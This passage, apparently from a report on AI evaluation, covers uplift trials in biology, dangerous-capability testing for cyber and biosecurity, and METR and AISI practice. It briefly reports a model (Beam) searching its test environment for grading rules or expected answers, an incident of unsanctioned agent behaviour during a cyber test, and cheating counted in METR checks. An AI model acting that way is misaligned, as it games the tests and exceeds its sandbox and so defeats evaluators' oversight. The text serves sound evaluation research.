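The study doesn't show how MAI-DxO compares with the specialists who would normally handle such cases. MAI-DxO simulated a panel of physicians, while each human physician worked alone. Nori and colleagues ask whether the proper comparison is with one physician or a hospital team, and the answer depends on who would otherwise treat the patient. A remote clinic may have only one generalist, but a large hospital can call in a specialist. The study also doesn't show how well physicians do when they use the AI, which a hospital would want to know. The follow-up study that EconoTimes describes won't test this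 either, because it will compare the AI's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

### Virologists in their own specialties

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has a stronger human baseline. It asks about laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the original 2025 study, virologists answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, according to Chan and colleagues, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

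The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the true ones and no others. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a guess would rarely succeed.

These virologists had specialist knowledge and a search engine, both of which Microsoft's physicians lacked in 2025, and o3 still scored about twice as high. But a virologist at work could also look at the experiment again, repeat a step or ask whoever did it last time. Virologists can't do these things when answering a written question, and a language model couldn't have done them anyway. Chan and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't establish that a model could carry out a whole experiment.

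Images complicate comparisons between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a full test of 279 questions, of which 172 need an image. Beam's developers used only the other 107. Experts scored 21.1% on those, which is the right human baseline for a text-only result and close to their 22.1% on the full test. A model's score could differ much more between the two versions, because a model that reads images badly would score higher without the image questions. Only a test that withholds the images, like those in *Mirage*, could show whether the dropped questions really need them.

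The 43.8% figure is now out of date. The November 2026 report places Beam among the best models on the text-only questions, but a text-only score can't be compared directly with o3's result on the full test.

### Measuring what a model adds

A model that beats experts on a written test won't necessarily help anybody who uses it. An *uplift trial* tests this by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. The usual comparison group has the internet but no language model. The *uplift* is the difference between the groups' results, or their ratio:

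uplift = accuracy with the model / accuracy without the model

The comparison group matters because a lot of information is already online. In an early classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots provided worrying biological information within an hour, but no group did the same exercise with only a search engine. Chan and colleagues cite two later studies that included this comparison. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, which wasn't statistically significant. An exercise by the research organization RAND found no significant difference.

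Newer models produced a very different result on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the gap. Refusals probably didn't reduce the gap much, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models.

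A ratio doesn't show how often people succeeded. An increase from 5% to 21% and one from 20% to 83% are both about fourfold, but only the second would leave most users with the right answer.

Four of the task sets also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not a model. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four. Experts with models might have done better still, so this result doesn't mean that expertise has stopped mattering.

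Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A novice chooses what to tell the model, much as a harness controls its inputs, and also decides which of its answers to believe. Novices can do both badly, so the 4.16 figure depends on their skill with the models as well as the models' knowledge. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

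### Little uplift in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory. Both groups could use online material such as videos, and one group also had language models from mid-2025. The models didn't significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the laboratory tasks, though novices who had them got somewhat further.

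Participants who used the models more didn't do better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because someone learning to handle cells needs to see it done. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident that the models helped, while people without them became more confident that models would help.

One trial tested work on a computer and the other tested work by hand, so their results don't contradict each other. The laboratory researchers offer two explanations for their weak result, and both may be true. Benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained people, and their own trial may understate what people could do with more practice using models. With only 153 people, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect, and the models it used are now well over a year old. Chan and colleagues mention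 the argument, from a later analysis, that such studies understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people think.

### Uplift over whom?

"Uplift" can mean different things even for the same task and model. In an invented example, novices with a new model and the internet get 40% of the answers right.

| Comparison group | Accuracy | Uplift from the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
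| Novices with no resources | 5% | 8 times |
| Novices with the internet | 10% | 4 times |
| Novices with the internet and last year's model | 32% | 1.25 times |
| Experts with the internet | 30% | 1.33 times |

A newspaper could report any of these figures as the new model's uplift. The eightfold figure includes everything a search engine could have supplied. The fourfold figure shows what language models add to internet access, the kind of comparison Zhang made. The 1.25 figure may be the most relevant to a company deciding whether to release the new model, because it shows how much difference the release would make if everyone already has last year's model. The comparison with experts shows whether the model can make up for missing expertise, but not how much it improves anyone's performance, because the two groups contain different people.

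A low figure isn't always reassuring, because gains can compound. If each year's model is 25% more accurate than the previous year's, accuracy rises 95% over three years, although no single release looks like a large step.

The internet-only group is also getting harder to create because some search engines now show answers written by AI, which is partly why Nori and colleagues banned them. An uplift trial that leaves those answers switched on gives its comparison group some help from a language model, which shrinks the measured uplift. Blocking the answers avoids this, but the comparison group then has a version of the internet that fewer and fewer people use.

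## Which inputs should a dangerous-capability evaluation provide?

An evaluator should decide what claim the result has to support before choosing the test's inputs. A developer might want to claim that no realistic attacker could break into a network with its model, that the model can break in, or that it breaks in by using what it reads in a manual. Each claim needs different inputs, and a developer that tests one claim but reports another may choose the wrong safeguards even if every score is correct.

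### Ruling a capability out

Suppose a developer wants to claim that criminals couldn't use its model to break into a company's network. The criminals would choose the tools, the instructions and how much computing to pay for. What matters is therefore the model's best score over all the conditions they could create:

relevant score = the maximum of score(c), over every condition c the actor could create

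Any condition the developer tests gives only a lower bound on this maximum, so the test should supply the most informative inputs and tools a realistic actor would have.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) refers to research in which elicitation improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Even the length of a test matters, because it limits how much of its own work and tool output a model can build on. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, leading models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task succeeded 80% of the time on cyber tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens extended this to tasks of about 14 hours. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no particular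 technical skill needed from the person running the model.

Shortcuts do little to weaken a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model fails even when the wording gives some answers away, it would probably fail without those clues too.

Extra help sometimes makes a model do worse, contrary to what the argument assumes. When Meta tried six sets of general instructions on its Code World Model, the model scored highest on each of four biology tests with either no instructions or a single line of encouragement. It did slightly worse with long prompts that told it to act as an expert or a panel of experts. An evaluator should therefore try several generous conditions and use the highest score.

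Even that score may be too low. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes some ordinary ways training a model on a task can fail to bring out its ability. The model might do better with a strategy no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, or it might need more examples than the tester has. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let an agent solve more tasks. Ruling out a capability always depends partly on a judgment about what the testers didn't try.

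### Showing that a capability exists

To show that a model can do something, a tester needs successes that don't come from shortcuts. The condition that gives the model the most help is less suitable here, because any added input may contain part of the answer. The tester should add ablations, such as withholding the question or replacing a hint with one from another task, and check whether the model still succeeds.

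Nobody can list every shortcut, so this claim can fail too. Testers can also remove too many questions, because questions with shortcuts, like those in WMDP, may still test real knowledge.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, advises evaluators in its guide to elicitation (METR, 2024) to collect specific evidence before excluding a task because the model may have memorized the solution. A long verbatim quotation from a known solution would count, as would a high score from an agent that showed little understanding of the task. An unusually high score isn't enough by itself. This rule is useful because without it, a developer could exclude any success it found inconvenient.

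Tasks with no known answer avoid much of the difficulty of telling whether a model solved a problem or memorized its solution. When GPT-5 found previously unknown flaws in real software, it could not have memorized the answers.

### Explaining how the model succeeds

To choose a safeguard, a developer may need to know which inputs a model relies on. Restricting access to a database may help if the model can plan an attack only with that database, but it will do nothing if the model learned the same information in training.

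To find out, the evaluator has to vary the inputs one at a time and in combination, since some may be redundant or useful only together.

Even testing every combination of inputs shows only which inputs success depends on, not why they help. A model might learn from a manual how the equipment works, or it might learn only the name of a product it already knows how to attack, and the scores would be the same either way. Distinguishing these explanations requires a further test, such as giving the model a manual with the right product name but the wrong instructions. The explanation may also not hold for the developer's next model.

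### A procedure in seven steps

1. Name the actor, and write down their skills, money, time, tools and access to the model. AISI's elicitation protocol distinguishes technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power, because an actor may have one without the others.
2. List the input conditions before running the test. Include a simple standard condition and the richest condition the actor could create.
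3. Use a separate set of practice tasks to find and fix faults in the harness and instructions.
4. Run partial-input baselines, and find out how far a short script or a count of simple features can get without the model.
5. Test the important inputs in combination, grouping those that the actor would probably obtain together.
6. Check that the supplied material is correct, which it wasn't for many of CyberGym's tasks.
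7. Report the full grid, with the score, number of attempts, token limit and cost for every condition. Where the details would help an attacker, the developer can give them to a regulator instead of publishing them.

A model that scores close to zero in the richest condition has few or no successes that a shortcut could explain, so evaluators can leave the baselines in step 4 until later.

### An invented waterworks

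In an invented example, a company wants to know whether criminals could use its new model to take over a waterworks' control system. The company builds 100 simulated waterworks. Its policy requires stronger safeguards unless the company can show that the model would succeed against fewer than 50 of the simulated waterworks.

The actor is a small criminal group with $5,000, ordinary computer skills and no inside help. The group can download the equipment makers' manuals and standard attack tools. The list of inputs doesn't include a network map because the group wouldn't have one.

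The company tests the model with and without the manuals, and with and without the attack tools. The conditions with tools also have a higher token limit. The model always receives the network's address and makes one attempt at each waterworks.

| Input condition | Success | Success after password change | Cost of 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address only | 30% | Not rerun | $100 |
| Address and manuals | 38% | 33% | $200 |
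| Address and tools | 36% | Not rerun | $900 |
| Address, manuals and tools | 62% | 56% | $1,000 |

A company that ran only the first condition would report 30%, well below the threshold. One that tested each input separately would find that the manuals add 8 points and the tools add 6. It might then predict 44% for both together, still below the threshold. The actual result is 62%, because the manuals explain which commands to send and the tools make it possible to send them.

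The company also runs a baseline without any AI. A short script tries every password printed in the manuals and opens 20 of the 100 systems. The designers had saved time by copying passwords from the manuals' worked examples.

With both inputs, the model had succeeded on 18 of those 20 systems and on 44 of the other 80. It might have got into some of the 18 without the printed passwords, so the company can't just subtract all 18 and report 44%, which is below the threshold. Instead, it changes the passwords and reruns the 20 systems, and the model gets into 12 of them. The corrected score is (44 + 12)/100, or 56%, down from 62%. The shortcut therefore accounts for 6 of the 32 points between the poorest and richest conditions.

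Whether 56% or 62% is the better figure depends on how many real waterworks leave the example passwords in place. If many do, trying those passwords is a realistic attack, and the company should have kept them.

Under the policy, the company needs evidence that the model's true success rate is below 50%, and a score of 56 out of 100 doesn't provide it. The score's 95% confidence interval is roughly 46% to 66%, so the test doesn't establish that the rate is above 50% either, but the policy doesn't require that. A policy should settle in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Otherwise, the company will decide after it has seen which answer suits it better.

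### Guidance and practice at METR and AISI

METR's guide recommends giving a model the best available harness and tools. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its memory. The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures into three groups.

| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fixes it, even during the final test, or counts the run as a success |
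| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, then leaves it |
| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Chooses either treatment |

Discounting spurious failures makes sense because an attacker would fix them. But an evaluator can misjudge which failures are spurious, and METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that discounting failures may lead to overestimating a model's capabilities. METR also described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

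Whether a failure counts as spurious or real depends on the tools available at the time. The 2024 guide lists as a real failure a model's trouble compressing a long task's history into its context. On ARC-AGI-3, two settings that OpenAI already used in its products removed much of that trouble.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an evaluator can argue for an upper limit on a model's capability. METR mainly measured the model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. METR estimated this at 2 hours 42 minutes, then looked for reasons why the estimate might be much too low.

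| Check | Resulting time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Remove seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Count cheating as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Use OpenAI's Codex harness | Less than an hour, on a somewhat different set of tasks |

METR also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million. It then projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most projection methods gave results below 20 hours, a level METR still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

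The argument also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR didn't verify. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. Outside evaluators can't easily avoid this dependence, because they can't test tools they don't know about.

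The poor result with Codex is partly consistent with METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compared these two commercial harnesses with METR's own general-purpose ones. Neither product significantly improved its model's time horizon. One reason may be that companies design such products for conversations with a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply. These results and the large gains on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that evaluators should test the developer's own harness but shouldn't assume that it is the best.

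In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time, and acknowledged that this limit understates what they can do. For the hardest tasks, it now also uses much larger limits and reports how the score changes as the limit rises. In one simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

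International guidance is less complete. The best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves the detailed design of harnesses and test environments to other guides.

### What two developers' reports can support

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* both cover models whose weights anyone can download. Both disclose a lot about inputs, so readers can check their conclusions.

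| Test | What the model received | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code World Model, Cybench hacking challenges | Two basic tools, ten attempts of 15 minutes | 10 of 40 solved |
| Code World Model, Hack The Box machines | The same, plus the types of flaw and the steps to follow | 0 of 10 taken over |
| Beam, private hacking challenges | A command line with standard security tools, up to 1,000 commands | 9 of 14 easy challenges solved, 0 of 1 expert |

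Three other open models solved between 7 and 11 Cybench challenges under the same rules as Meta's Code World Model, so Meta's model was no better than models that people could already download. The result does little to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* acknowledges that richer tools, memory and planning might reveal abilities that its simple harness missed.

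The Hack The Box failure looks like stronger evidence of a limit because the testers gave the model so much information. When it failed a step, they even gave it the correct output so it could continue. But they were generous only with information, and an attacker with fewer hints could have better tools and spend days on one machine. Meta checked the time limit and found that successful runs usually finished well before 15 minutes and that longer runs added almost nothing. That is the right check, though its result might change with a better harness.

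Meta also didn't test what somebody could achieve by retraining the model for harmful use. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for a model with public weights, because one expert can retrain it and share the result with everyone else.

Reflection, the company behind Beam, used its own general-purpose harness, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says a stronger harness could raise the score materially, but argues that the drop from medium to hard challenges is too large for this to change the overall picture. The results on the easy challenges cast doubt on that argument. Beam solved only 9 of 14, while most of the models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of them, even though Beam solved the second-highest number of hard challenges. METR's guide treats failure on relatively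 easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation. Reading the transcripts of the five failures would show whether Beam lacked the skill or failed for a trivial reason.

The number of attempts also affects the score. On a test of getting dangerous DNA sequences past suppliers' screening, Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt and 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone who can tell which attempt worked.

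Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor another open model, Kimi K3, gives novices material help, but this goes further than its evidence. In a small trial, 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56.

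The trial couldn't show this, because nobody worked without a model. Participants also had to rely on their assigned model alone, whereas a real novice would have the internet. The groups were also small. If a model substantially helped one novice in ten, a group of ten would include nobody it helped that much about 35% of the time. The trial is weak evidence that Beam helps novices less than Kimi K3 does.

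Both companies mainly asked whether their model adds to the danger from existing open models. Testing every model under the same conditions suits that question. But a richer input can change which model scores highest, so supporting a claim about relative danger also requires comparing the models under the conditions an attacker would create.

### Cost, comparability and leaks

Computing costs are only a limited reason to avoid rich inputs. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The total grows because reliable results need many tasks and repeated attempts. Gains also get more expensive, since each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An evaluator can save money by running the cheap conditions first, because if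 the model passes the threshold without shortcuts, the expensive conditions can't change the decision.

Comparability is a more serious concern, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harnesses showed. Evaluators should keep a fixed standard condition so that people can follow progress over time, and report its result next to the tailored one, much as ARC Prize now does.

However, a test that keeps an old token limit to keep results comparable understates how capable models are and how fast they are improving. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones do. For models released over roughly the past year, it estimated that progress was about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

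Rich inputs can also contain the solution. One of Meta's tests consists of questions that usually require access to a particular scientific paper. The models did much better with a search tool, but Meta had loaded the tool with every paper the questions came from. The result shows that the models can find and use the right paper in a prepared library. A real user would have to search a much larger collection, which might not contain the answer.

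Banning search would make the test less realistic. A better rule is to allow whatever help the actor would also find for their real target. This rule allows a public manual but excludes a published solution to a benchmark puzzle, because real targets don't come with published solutions. Using private tasks and reading the transcripts both reduce the risk of leaks. Reflection's researchers found Beam searching its test environment for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but it might have on a carelessly built test.

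Internet access also creates a danger during the test, since an agent could attack a real system. AISI published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behavior during a routine cyber evaluation, and later described security changes to its test environment. An evaluator may have to replace the live internet with a saved copy and report the difference.

### When to stop adding inputs

Somebody can always suggest another tool or a better prompt, so a developer needs a rule for when to stop. Under METR's guide, evaluators can stop once they have fixed all spurious failures and addressed the major remaining types of failure. If new types keep appearing, it is enough to address the five most important causes. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. The number five is arbitrary, but the declaration is useful because another team can test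 it later.

AISI is developing a measure called the "minimum informative budget", which it identifies by checking whether more computing still lets the model solve harder tasks. The security company Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the token limit rises, then climbs again when agents waste tokens on hopeless attempts. The lowest point helps an evaluator spend money efficiently, but it isn't a limit on what the model can do, and an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay far more.

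A practical rule is to stop when further inputs couldn't reasonably change the decision. At the invented waterworks, the company can stop at 56%, since more help for the model would only strengthen the case for safeguards. A score below the threshold requires more work. Suppose another model scores 38%, and each doubling of the token limit adds 4 points. If that continues, three doublings would bring it to 50%, so the company can't rule the capability out if the criminals could afford eight times as many tokens. The company has a reasonable case for stopping if extra tokens no longer raise the score, the transcripts show no fixable faults, and the next most promising tool adds nothing.

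That case should have an expiry date. METR limited its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the next six months and made it conditional on no sudden break in the trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. A developer should also repeat the test when a better harness or a new tool becomes available, because attackers can use either with a model that is already public.
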